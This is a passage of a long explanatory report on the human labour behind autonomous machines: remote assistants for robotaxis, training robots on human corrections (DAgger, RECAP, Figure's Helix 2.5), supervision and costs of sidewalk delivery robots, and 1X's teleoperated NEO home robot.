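In an older post, *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman disputes the idea that robotaxis need a little help only while they are learning, and accuses the industry of using it to avoid responsibility for removing safety drivers too early. The argument also has a technical side. A confused car may not ask for help, so the request rate may fall because the software has become more capable, or because it has become more confident without being right more often. Telling which is happening would require comparing the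 request rate with the rate of mistakes the cars made without asking.

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman argues more broadly that driving is only one of the things people do around such machines. Koopman expects people to remain as operators, supervisors, decision-makers, responders, standbys and maintainers, some on site and some remote. A taxi driver does several of these jobs unnoticed.

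Waking passengers is one of them. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles and woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. A remote worker had tried to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, and Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025. Only about 3% end with a trip to hospital, but if the remote worker can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack.

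Calls about sleeping passengers grow roughly in proportion to the number of rides, however well the car drives, so they belong in the first row of the table. A cabin sensor that reliably detected breathing would spare ambulance crews most of these trips, but somebody would still have to come and wake the passenger.

Passengers also leave doors open, which the companies pay nearby gig workers to close, and phones on the seat, which someone has to find and return. At least two women have given birth in a Waymo. During one of the births, in San Francisco, the car detected "unusual activity", and a remote worker called to check on the passenger and then contacted 911.

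Police and firefighters also need someone to talk to. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a robotaxi with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker or microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so a firefighter can drive it away. In March 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). In July, the federal road safety regulator wrote to robotaxi companies about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders.

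Public employees provide much of the backup in these cases. Smith told Bloomberg that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving, and that a company has less reason to solve a problem when someone else deals with it. San Francisco officials made the same complaint at the March hearing, and Waymo's representatives accepted that clearing its cars was not the first responders' job. A company could therefore cut its own remote staff and appear more autonomous while the city did more of the work.

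### The case that the dependence is small

Defenders of the industry can answer that a new situation doesn't have to produce a request for help. Human drivers usually cope with things they have never seen because they understand roughly what is going on, and better models should do the same. Rare situations would still occur, but fewer and fewer of them would reach an assistant. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence for this, and so is Waymo's statement that its software resolves most requests before anyone answers. Waymo's new way of marking blackouts also removes much of one kind of request from every car at once. But three cars entered closed lanes within days of an update meant to keep cars out of them, so a fix can also fail across the whole fleet.

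The safe stop that Aurora requires of its trucks supports a second reply. If a vehicle can always reach safety when nobody answers, remote help saves time and money but is not needed for safety, and a company may buy as much or as little as it likes. This argument works fairly well for a truck beside a freeway with a wide shoulder but badly in a dense city, where a car waiting at a dark intersection may be safe for its occupants and still delay a patient by 40 minutes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also pointed out that the argument holds only if the vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance, and in Wuhan at least one car apparently couldn't.

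The remaining counterargument rests on the staffing ratio that Human Progress cited. That ratio is good evidence about ordinary driving, and it shows that people in an office aren't steering the cars.

Lifts lost their attendants decades ago and are considered automatic, yet they still have emergency phones, and firefighters still free the people inside when the power fails, as it did in San Francisco on 20 December. If remote assistants end up like the person who answers a lift's emergency phone, Koopman's forecast will have come true without embarrassing the industry much. For now, assistants do more than that, because they still answer questions that determine whether a car goes. Regular figures for the share of sessions that change the vehicle's plan, which Markey requested without success, would show how fast this part of the job is shrinking.

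The comparison with lifts fails in an emergency because a stuck robotaxi, unlike a stuck lift, can block the road that rescuers need. SFMTA has therefore asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans in proportion to the size of their fleets and, when a city requests it, to test those plans in exercises with the city's emergency services.

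## Training robots on human corrections

The technical argument for treating human backup as temporary is that every takeover gives engineers training data for the next version of the software. 1X is relying on data from the sessions its staff run in customers' homes, and delivery companies are relying on their logs of remote driving. Corrections teach robots things that ordinary demonstrations don't, but they become scarcer as the robot improves, and a robot that has learned a lot from them may still need someone to step in.

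### Why copying an expert is not enough

Engineers usually teach a robot a chore by imitation learning. An operator guides the robot through the chore many times, and the engineers train a policy, the software that turns camera images into movements, to copy the operator. Because the operator rarely makes mistakes, the recordings contain few situations that follow one. When the robot makes a mistake, it soon reaches a situation unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

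Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how fast these errors can pile up. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the policy errs with probability ε in the situations an expert would meet. At each step there is a chance ε that the robot makes its first mistake, after which it may get all the remaining steps wrong. In the worst case, it therefore makes about T²ε mistakes. If an expert has instead shown the policy what to do in the situations the robot itself gets into, and the policy errs there with probability ε, mistakes no longer compound and the expected number is about Tε.

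With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, Tε is one mistake per task. T²ε is 1,000, which is every step, so the bound rules out nothing. In a more realistic case, a robot that never recovers from its first mistake would get 368 steps wrong on average. Ross and colleagues cite another such case, in which one mistake spoils the later outputs until a second mistake happens to cancel it, and their formula gives about 284 wrong steps. The same error rate can thus mean one mistake or several hundred, and the gap widens for longer tasks because doubling T doubles Tε but quadruples T²ε.

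Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. While the policy controls the robot, the expert states the correct action for each situation it encounters. Engineers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the policy on all of it and repeat the process.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In *Super Tux Kart*, a person demonstrated steering around a track that floats in space, recording about 1,000 steps per lap. A policy that only copied these laps kept falling off. Adding more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copying policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings had no examples of getting free.

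The better guarantee depends on whether the expert can undo the robot's mistakes. The full bound is uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, but if nobody can undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying. The theory therefore supports learning from corrections much more strongly for folding laundry, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, than for driving, where nobody can undo hitting someone. The ε in the bound is the error rate in the situations the robot gets into, which are usually harder than the expert's.

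### One turn of the loop

In its original form, DAgger asks the expert to name the right action at every step while the software stays in control, which is slow and awkward for a person. HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), published in 2019, lets the expert watch and take over when the policy struggles. A later system, BC-Z, used such takeovers across many tasks to teach recovery, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recounts. For a robot that folds shirts, one turn of the loop goes like this:

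1. Engineers deploy the current policy, and the robot folds shirts while an operator watches.
2. A sleeve catches and the robot keeps pulling. The operator takes control, frees the sleeve and hands control back.
3. The system logs the camera images and movements of the whole attempt, with a tag for who was in control at each moment.
4. A person labels the attempt as a success or a failure. The operator's movements need no further label, because they are themselves the answer to the question of what to do with a caught sleeve.
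5. Engineers add the attempt to the earlier data and retrain the policy.
6. They put the new policy on the robots, and the operator goes back to watching.

Most groups keep the policy fixed during each round. *Mulligan*, a Stanford study by Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), explains that physical robots need stable behaviour and that a fixed policy lets engineers trace every failure in a round to one version of the software.

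The seconds before a takeover are informative because they contain the robot's mistake. By taking over, the operator labels them as a failure without any extra work. Plain HG-DAgger doesn't learn from them because it copies only the human's actions. Newer methods also train a value function, a second network that estimates from images how close the robot is to finishing its task. A sudden drop in that estimate points to the action that caused the problem.

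However, the operator often takes over well after the real mistake. If a robot drops an object while carrying it, the correction shows the robot how to pick it up again, but learning not to drop it would be more useful. In such cases, Ankile and colleagues have the operator finish the correction, put everything back where it started and demonstrate the whole task from there. Each extra demonstration counts against the same budget of supervised attempts.

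### Physical Intelligence's coffee, laundry and boxes

Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot software, combined corrections with trial and error in a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*). RECAP starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The company had pre-trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. It then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of one task and had two-armed robots attempt that task hundreds of times. Operators watched some of the attempts and took over when needed, and people scored every attempt.

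The engineers used these attempts to train a value function that estimates how many steps remain until success. With it, they marked each action positive if it moved the robot towards the goal faster than expected over the next 50 steps, or about a second, and negative if it did not. They automatically marked human corrections positive. They then trained the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an additional input. When the robot is working, this input is always set to positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that led to progress.

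| Task | Time allowed | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with corrections | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 600 | none | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour |
| Folding varied laundry | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | More than twice as many items per hour, about half as many failures |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 | Over 90% success, more than twice as many drinks per hour, about half as many failures |
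| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 seconds | 1,200 | 720 | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |

The baseline was the same model trained only on demonstrations. Amin and colleagues counted attempts rather than robot hours, but if every attempt had used all the time allowed, the espresso data would have taken about 47 hours to collect and the box data about 320. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

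Amin and colleagues did not train the same task with and without corrections, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them. The T-shirt policy improved without corrections, from the robot's own attempts and people's scores. In another test, the robot reached 97% at folding an orange T-shirt with the collar always facing up. According to the main text, this came from learning without intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction attempts for the same test. Amin and colleagues think that corrections are mostly good for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot options it would not have tried. They write that taking over disrupts the robot's work, and that even expert operators are inconsistent and can't teach it to go faster.

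A cleaner comparison comes from a simulation. *DreamVLA* (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on four tasks and gave each version the same number of recorded runs, either all demonstrations or partly corrections that an expert supplied after the robot had gone wrong. Success rates over 100 trials per task were:

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
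| 200 runs, demonstrations only | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 runs, demonstrations only | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 800 runs, including three rounds of corrections | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Quadrupling the number of demonstrations barely helped, as in the kart game, while corrections made two previously impossible tasks possible. Corrections helped less on the two tasks that demonstrations had already partly taught. The pattern seems to be similar with real cloth. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes clothes-folding experiments in which additional expert demonstrations brought diminishing returns but corrections at the points of failure kept helping.

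### How fast the need for help falls

The best commercial figures come from Weave Robotics, whose laundry-folding robots run on Physical Intelligence's models. Remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robot worked by itself 92% of the time at a dry cleaner's. If requests never overlapped, one specialist could look after about 12 robots.

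Physical Intelligence also compared two versions of the model, one pre-trained with Weave's own data, on full loads of laundry. According to Sacra's *Intervention decline drives Weave margins*, an investor profile, this data cut interventions by 50% and missed grasps by 42%. This is direct evidence that robots' working experience reduces their need for people. Sacra also notes that Weave's margins will improve only if interventions fall faster than the number of robots grows. Waymo faces the same problem with its assistants.

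In experiments that follow a robot over several rounds of corrections, failures decline steadily but not dramatically. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), plain HG-DAgger raised success from 79.9% to 87.3% over five rounds, cutting failures by a little more than a third. If every five rounds cut failures by the same proportion, the robot would need about 33 rounds to go from failing one time in five to one time in a hundred. The paper also shows that adding noise to the recorded corrections usually speeds up the improvement.

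*Training in Deployment* (2026) describes retraining a robot while it was at work. In one session of inserting bits, the operator's share of the work fell as the updates arrived. The paper treats this as a lighter load on the supervisor, not as a separate measure of autonomy. That caution is right, because the share also depends on how readily the operator steps in.

### Learning from video of people

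Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, is trying to reduce its need for robot data of any kind. It pays people to film themselves doing chores and ordinary jobs, which requires no robot or operator. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that they upload 30 minutes of video every second and have been paid $15 million so far. The uploads come to about 43,000 hours a day before filtering, roughly as much as all the robot demonstrations Physical Intelligence used for pre-training. In Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone.

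Figure tested the approach in September 2026 with Helix 2.5, a model that it pre-trained on Index. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". He meant only that the model had not been trained on those homes or the objects in them. Figure had trained it on each of the three chores with data from other places, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a report from the Chinese site Tencent Tech (腾讯科技).

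Figure published the complete test data in a technical blog post, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the technology site GeekPark. The robots had 140 trials at each chore, and a trial counted as a failure if it ran over time or if a person had to intervene for safety:

| Chore | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in the right position, bed covered | 94 (67%) |
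| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

Overall, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A model with the same task data but no Index pre-training succeeded about 9% of the time. The previous model, Helix 02, needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate in a single location with half as much task data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

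Two competitors criticised the results. Tony Zhao, co-founder of Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's robot had folded 778 of 785 garments correctly. Each Sunday trial involved one garment, whereas each of Figure's towel trials involved four towels. If the four towels succeeded or failed independently, a 62% success rate implies about 89% per towel, still well below Sunday's 99%. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, said the results proved that imitation learning does not generalise. That claim is too strong, because the two models had the same task data, so the rise from 9% to 56% must reflect something that carried over from the video.

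Zhao's objection is harder to answer, and Figure's main reply is that more data will help. It trained models on one, two, four and eight times a base amount of Index data, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell with every doubling. Figure predicted the fourth result almost exactly from the first three. But this error, the ε of Ross and colleagues, is measured on recorded movements, and a robot with a small ε can still fail often in a long chore. For whole chores, Figure has published only the results with and without Index, which can't show how success will grow with more data.

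Physical Intelligence also uses human video, but combines it with robot data. In one test, it used robot recordings to teach a model to place eggs in cartons and human video to show it how to sort them by colour. Approaches like these can reduce the work of operating robots for training. They don't yet remove the need for human backup in service, because at a 56% success rate somebody has to finish nearly half of the chores.

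### Limits of learning from corrections

The first limit is that corrections become rarer as the robot improves. In one example from Ankile and colleagues, a policy succeeded 86% of the time, so an operator had to watch about seven attempts to see one failure. At a 98% success rate, the operator would have to watch 50, and at 99.9%, 1,000. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a clothes-folding system, uses the falling rate of human takeovers as a signal to stop collecting data.

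Engineers can counter this by choosing where the robot starts. In the same example, 95% of the failures occurred in 25% of the starting positions, so the robot failed in more than half of its attempts from those positions and in about 1% of its attempts from the rest. Ankile and colleagues start part of each round at positions where the robot has just failed and spread the remaining attempts over positions it has not tried. Combined with a value function, this raised final success on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over HG-DAgger. The evaluators scored the 2,550 test attempts without knowing which method they were watching.

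Staging hard situations works in a laboratory, where the operator puts the objects in place. A robotaxi company can stage some of them on a test track or in simulation, but it can't repeat a city's power cut, and rare events make up much of what its human assistants still handle.

A wide range of conditions also makes learning harder. Ankile and colleagues describe a simulated task in which a method that learns from human interventions reached 94% when the objects always started in a small area, but only 2% when they could start anywhere in a large one. Corrections from one narrow setting may therefore be a poor guide to how much help the robot will need elsewhere.

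Operators also correct only what they notice. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience operating robots supervised a simulated one on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. A robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong result gives them no such cue. As a robot improves, operators have less to do, which makes it harder to stay alert.

An alternative is to let the software ask for help, as Waymo's cars do. ThriftyDAgger requests an intervention when a situation looks unfamiliar or failure seems likely. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model of task progress to trigger requests, and raised the robot's unaided success on all four tasks where it retrained the policy. But these methods work only as well as their estimates of novelty, risk or progress. A car that is "driving confused without realizing it", in Koopman's phrase, doesn't request help,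 so it produces no correction to train on.

Human corrections may be poor. *Q-OIL* used a near-optimal policy to compare each human action with the robot action it replaced, and the human's was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. *ROVE* (2026) also treats takeovers of humanoids as data of mixed quality, and cites work in which a mismatch between the operator's pose and the robot's at the moment of takeover caused sudden jumps. RECAP marks every correction as good, which this evidence does not support. The remote assistant in Novi wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals, and a company that trained on that answer without checking it would have taught its cars to pass school buses.

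Correcting a robot also becomes difficult when it is nearly as good as the person. Amin and colleagues used no corrections for T-shirts partly because the robot had become almost as fast as the people who trained it. After that, the robot has to improve through its own attempts and somebody's judgement of the results.

Corrections are still a valid reason to keep people while a robot is learning, but they are weaker evidence that those people can later be removed. If corrections stop improving the software, the robot may have stopped failing, but the operators may also have stopped noticing its failures, or the retraining may have stopped fixing them. Only the first would justify removing the operators. In Ankile and colleagues' data collection rounds, the operator and robot together completed 98% of attempts, which doesn't show how well the robot would do alone.

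Companies can justify removing human help only by testing robots without it, over enough attempts and in the places where the robots will work. By the same arithmetic used for robotaxi deaths, showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand chores takes about 3,000 chores without a failure. Physical Intelligence's best policies still fail several times per hundred attempts, which an office or factory can tolerate if someone is nearby to clean up.

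## Sidewalk delivery robots: from remote pilots to supervised fleets

Some sidewalk meal-delivery companies began with a person steering each robot remotely. Remote staff now mostly supervise several robots at once and step in when one gets stuck or has to cross a road. The robots are slow and light enough to stop safely in most places, so they need less urgent help than robotaxis do. But stopping on a railway line is unsafe, and a stopped robot can block a narrow sidewalk.

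### What the remote staff do

Three Colombian entrepreneurs founded Kiwibot in 2017, and it started out around the University of California's campus in Berkeley. At first, employees in Medellín, 3,800 miles away, steered each robot along its whole route, according to a New York Times article, *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It*. They could do this from another continent because the robots were slow. At 2 miles per hour, a robot moves about 27 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay.

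Kiwibot made more than 60,000 deliveries in about two years. Its pilots' role later changed, but they stayed in Colombia. Kiwibot's *Are robots safe for pedestrians* describes the company's robots as semi-autonomous, with remote and on-site staff to help when needed.

Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company that launched in 2020, also began with remote operators. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots* describes a video-game-style interface through which each operator supervises several robots and can take control of one in under 300 milliseconds. In October 2025 the company hired Bolei Zhou, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, to run a laboratory that would use five years of data from its robots, according to Szkutak (2025) in *Coco Robotics taps UCLA professor to lead new physical AI research lab*. Coco plans to train navigation software directly on those records,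 much as other companies train robots on human corrections. Zhou (2025) writes in *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* that the goal is to make the robots as reliable as human couriers "and beyond".

In February 2026 Coco Robotics (2026) launched its Coco 2 robot and presented it as "the shift from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". A month earlier, the company had told the public that people monitored its robots in real time. "Full autonomy" therefore seems to mean that the robots drive themselves, though people may still monitor them.

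Starship Technologies has the largest fleet, with more than 3,000 robots in eight countries. It announced its ten millionth delivery in April 2026. The company says its robots cross roads at Level 4 "without active human supervision", according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries*. Sacra writes that the fleet drives itself over 99% of the time and remote operators step in when necessary.

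That last 1% could mean very little human work or quite a lot, because a share of driving time doesn't show how often people step in. Starship's totals of 22 million kilometres and about 200 million road crossings come to 2.2 kilometres and 20 crossings per delivery. At a walking pace of 5 kilometres per hour, the drive takes about 26 minutes, 1% of which is 16 seconds. But if people helped with 1% of the crossings, they would be involved in almost one delivery in five and get about 1,250 requests a day across the fleet.

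The figure could also get worse. Starship Technologies began in 2018 in what it calls closed, controlled environments and is now moving from university campuses to grocery delivery on open city streets. It says it can operate reliably there, but those streets will be harder for the robots than campus paths were.

Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, gives the most detail because it is a listed company. According to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), remote supervisors watch video from the fleet and help robots at intersections or when they can't find a way through. If a robot runs out of battery or breaks down, a nearby employee repairs it or brings it back. Outside contractors do some of the remote piloting, partly from centres abroad.

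Serve doesn't give a staffing ratio there, saying only that one supervisor can oversee "multiple deliveries simultaneously". Its headcount allows a rough estimate. At the end of 2024, Serve had just over 100 robots and about 54 operations employees, or about two robots per employee. A year later it had just over 2,000 robots and about 186 operations employees, or about 11 robots per employee. However, only about 800 robots were making deliveries on an average day in early 2026, which lowers the ratio to about four. The number of robots per remote supervisor could be well above or below these figures, because operations staff include depot and roadside crews but not the contractors.

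Serve is also the most open about keeping humans involved. It argues that robots that are "mostly automated but can rely on occasional human support" are much quicker and cheaper to develop than fully autonomous ones, and that people are especially useful for safety-critical decisions. Sacra reports that Serve's target is less than 5% of miles under remote control, so people would still do some remote driving.

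In the previous year's report, its *Form 10-K* for 2024, Serve Robotics called it inadequate to rely on people for safety, because people make mistakes and data networks often fail. The two positions are compatible if the robot handles split-second reactions and a person handles decisions that require judgement. Serve's robots brake automatically if a supervisor's command would cause a collision. But this safeguard, like the ability of Waymo's cars to reject advice, works only when the sensors can detect the danger.

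### What remote staff cost per delivery

*The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, an essay on Starship and Serve, describes how to calculate the operator cost per delivery by dividing an operator's pay by the number of deliveries that the operator's robots complete. The table below assumes that an operator costs $20 an hour. Halving that figure would halve the results.

The delivery rate matters just as much. If a trip takes 26 minutes and loading takes a few more, a robot that always has an order waiting can make about two deliveries an hour. Real fleets are far less busy. Starship Technologies reports that its cumulative deliveries rose from 7.1 million in 2024 to 9.6 million in 2025. The increase works out to about 6,800 deliveries a day, or a little over two per robot for a fleet of 3,000. The table's last column assumes two deliveries in a 12-hour day, which is roughly how long Serve's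 active robots are available.

| Robots per operator | Labour per delivery, two deliveries an hour | Labour per delivery, two deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $120 |
| 3 | $3.33 | $40 |
| 20 | $0.50 | $6 |

The last column is a worst case. Starship's average includes robots that were under repair or not yet in service, and a company with a shared pool of operators doesn't need to pay one to watch idle robots. If robots needed an operator for only 1% of driving time, as Sacra's figure implies, and operators spent no time waiting between robots, remote labour would cost about nine cents per delivery.

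When robots are busy, going from one robot per operator to three saves $6.67 per delivery, going from three to twenty saves another $2.83, and removing the operator altogether saves only the last 50 cents. Whether those 50 cents are worth pursuing depends on the price a company is aiming for. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) says the company's deliveries already cost $3 to $4 less than a courier's and gives a long-term target of about $1. An operator cost of 50 cents would take up half of that, so Starship has good reason to go far beyond 20 robots per operator.

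The essay also argues that human labor never gets cheaper per minute as a fleet grows. But companies can hire cheaper labor, as Kiwibot did in Medellín and as Serve may be doing with its contractors abroad.

For Serve, a shortage of orders is a bigger problem than the cost of supervision. In the second quarter of 2026, Serve had revenue of $3.2 million, while its services cost $12.0 million to provide (Serve Robotics, 2026). Removing remote staff would have closed that gap only if they made up almost three-quarters of the cost. Advertising brought in nearly half of Serve's food-delivery revenue. The company cut its revenue forecast for the year to between $9 million and $10 million because it was getting fewer Uber Eats orders than expected. Revenue then fell to about $2.8 million in the third quarter (Sanders, 2026).

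### Why stopping is usually cheap

A sidewalk robot does little damage if it hits something because it is light and slow, and a moving object's energy grows with its weight and the square of its speed. According to Muhlenberg College's student guide *What is Kiwibot?*, a Kiwibot weighs about 45 pounds empty and travels at up to 2 miles per hour. An empty Kiwibot at top speed therefore has about 8 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,500-kilogram car at 25 miles per hour has about 94,000 joules, more than 10,000 times as much.

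A stopped robot also has no passengers to strand and usually no traffic behind it, so it can wait for a remote worker almost anywhere. A long wait usually just means the food arrives cold. Serve's robots have mechanical brakes that stop them if the power or computer fails. On most sidewalks, a robot can therefore reach a minimal risk condition by stopping where it is.

The advantage shrinks as companies make their robots faster. Serve's newest model can reach 11 miles per hour, where it has 30 times the kinetic energy it has at 2 miles per hour. Serve claimed in its report for 2024 that a car carries over a thousand times more kinetic energy than a robot, but it left out the figure when it made the same comparison in its report for 2025.

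In some places, standing still is the wrong response:

- **Road crossings.** A robot that stops halfway is in the path of cars. Serve programs its robots to cross only at controlled intersections on a "walk" signal, and it has supervisors to help there.
- **Level crossings.** A train can't steer around a robot or stop quickly for it. A brake that locks when the power fails would hold the robot on the track.
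- **Narrow sidewalks.** Most pedestrians can step around a stationary robot, but a wheelchair user may have no way past if it blocks the path or the ramp at the kerb.
- **Emergency scenes.** Firefighters and police may need the robot to leave, so it has to understand their instructions or have someone on the line who does.

In all four, a remote worker has to act quickly.

### A robot on the railway line

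On 15 January 2026, a Coco robot stopped on a level crossing in Miami, and a Brightline passenger train destroyed it. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said the robot had been on the tracks for about 15 minutes, according to Futurism's *On the Rails*. An Uber Eats courier had already contacted Coco to report its location. Nobody was hurt, and the train was able to continue.

After a train destroyed one of its delivery robots in Miami, Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure" and said the robot was not making a delivery at the time, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT*. The company listed real-time human monitoring among its safety measures in a statement reprinted in *Food delivery robot destroyed by train after stopping on tracks*. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the people who do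 this monitoring "human safety pilots".

The press accounts don't describe what the pilot saw or did. If the failure also cut the connection, the pilot may have seen nothing, though losing contact with a robot on a railway line should raise an alarm. If the connection held, the pilot may have watched the robot without being able to move it. In either case, somebody had to reach the robot in person or warn the railway. Better driving software or a more skilful remote driver would not have helped. US railways post an emergency telephone number at level crossings, and 15 minutes is long enough for a call. As with the stranded robotaxis in San Francisco, the first person to respond did not work for the operator.

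Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) describes a similar collision in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday, which would be the next day. This may be a second collision or a confused account of the first. Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the NTSB on 28 January asking about the Miami collision. He noted that the robot was small compared with the train and said he could imagine a far more severe crash. That concern applies more to robotaxis and driverless trucks, which also cross railway lines.

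### Crowded sidewalks and city limits

On 31 August, a woman in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots filling the sidewalk. The video went viral as residents complained about blocked sidewalks, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). Coco said a "deployment error" had made several robots reroute at the same time as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The company apologised. Each robot was moving slowly and could stop safely, but together they blocked the path. As with Waymo's cars in the power cut, a shared cause had affected many machines at once.

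The City of Chicago (2022) announced a small two-year pilot to find out whether robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Coco began deliveries there in December 2024, and Serve followed in September 2025 in 14 neighbourhoods. By December 2025 a resident, Josh Robertson, had started a petition to pause the programme, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Another resident, whose security camera had recorded a robot crash in West Town, told Government Technology that the robots didn't really bother him and had "some issues to work out".

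Early in 2026 both companies tried to expand across the city's entire 1st Ward. The ward's alderman, Daniel La Spata, surveyed residents, and 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with the plan, the Chicago Sun-Times reported. People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to respond, so the figure may overstate the opposition. La Spata limited the companies to the parts of the ward they already served. The city had only about 100 robots at the time, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026).

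The city council of Glendale, California, went further and voted 3–2 for a moratorium, which forced Serve to pause there. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reports that officials wanted to learn more about who was operating the robots and how they affected residents and restaurants.

Serve told investors in its report for 2025 that incidents involving robots and people with disabilities had led some jurisdictions to ban or restrict the robots. More than 25 states have laws that explicitly permit the robots, and Serve says more cities have welcomed them than banned them. A year earlier, it wrote that cities welcoming them "far exceed the few examples" of bans.

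Restricting delivery robots can also endanger pedestrians, because deliveries may shift to cars, which are much more dangerous to them. Serve estimated in its report for 2024 that over 95% of its deliveries would otherwise have gone by private vehicle. The estimate comes from Serve's own data, but it is plausible for takeaway meals in American cities.

Even a robot that drives perfectly takes up space on the sidewalk, so better software or more remote operators would not fully resolve the complaints in Chicago. Local limits could therefore stop these fleets from growing before software problems do. Glendale's question about who operates the robots has also become harder to answer, because some of Serve's remote pilots work for other companies in other countries.

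## 1X NEO: remote operators in the home as a temporary stage

1X Technologies, a robot maker that began in Norway and now has its headquarters in California, wants its staff to remotely operate its humanoid robot, NEO, in customers' homes. They would see inside the homes through the robot's cameras and do chores with its hands, whereas delivery robot operators see sidewalks and street corners. 1X says it will rely on these operators less as NEO learns the chores.

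### The offer of October 2025

1X opened pre-orders for NEO on 28 October 2025, as eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* reported. According to Oitzman's *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (2025), customers could buy a NEO for $20,000, with priority delivery in 2026, or subscribe for $499 a month. 1X planned to deliver mainly in the United States at first and to start expanding to other countries in 2027.

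NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and runs for about four hours on a charge. 1X promised that NEO would open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. If there is a chore NEO can't do on its own, such as laundry, the owner can book a session in Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee operates the robot remotely.

1X writes on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot "works autonomously by default" but also that early owners will get "basic autonomy", so the default seems to cover a few simple jobs. The company's website also shows NEO vacuuming, folding laundry and unloading the dishwasher, but 1X has not specified which functions will work without a person, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

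### An Expert Mode session

Press accounts, chiefly Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) and Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), from a Russian technology magazine, describe a session like this:

1. The owner picks a chore in the app and sets a time for it.
2. The owner approves the connection. Without this approval, the operator cannot take control.
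3. At the agreed time, a 1X employee in the United States puts on a virtual-reality headset and sees the room through NEO's cameras.
4. The light rings on the robot's head, which 1X calls ear rings, change colour to show that a person is connected.
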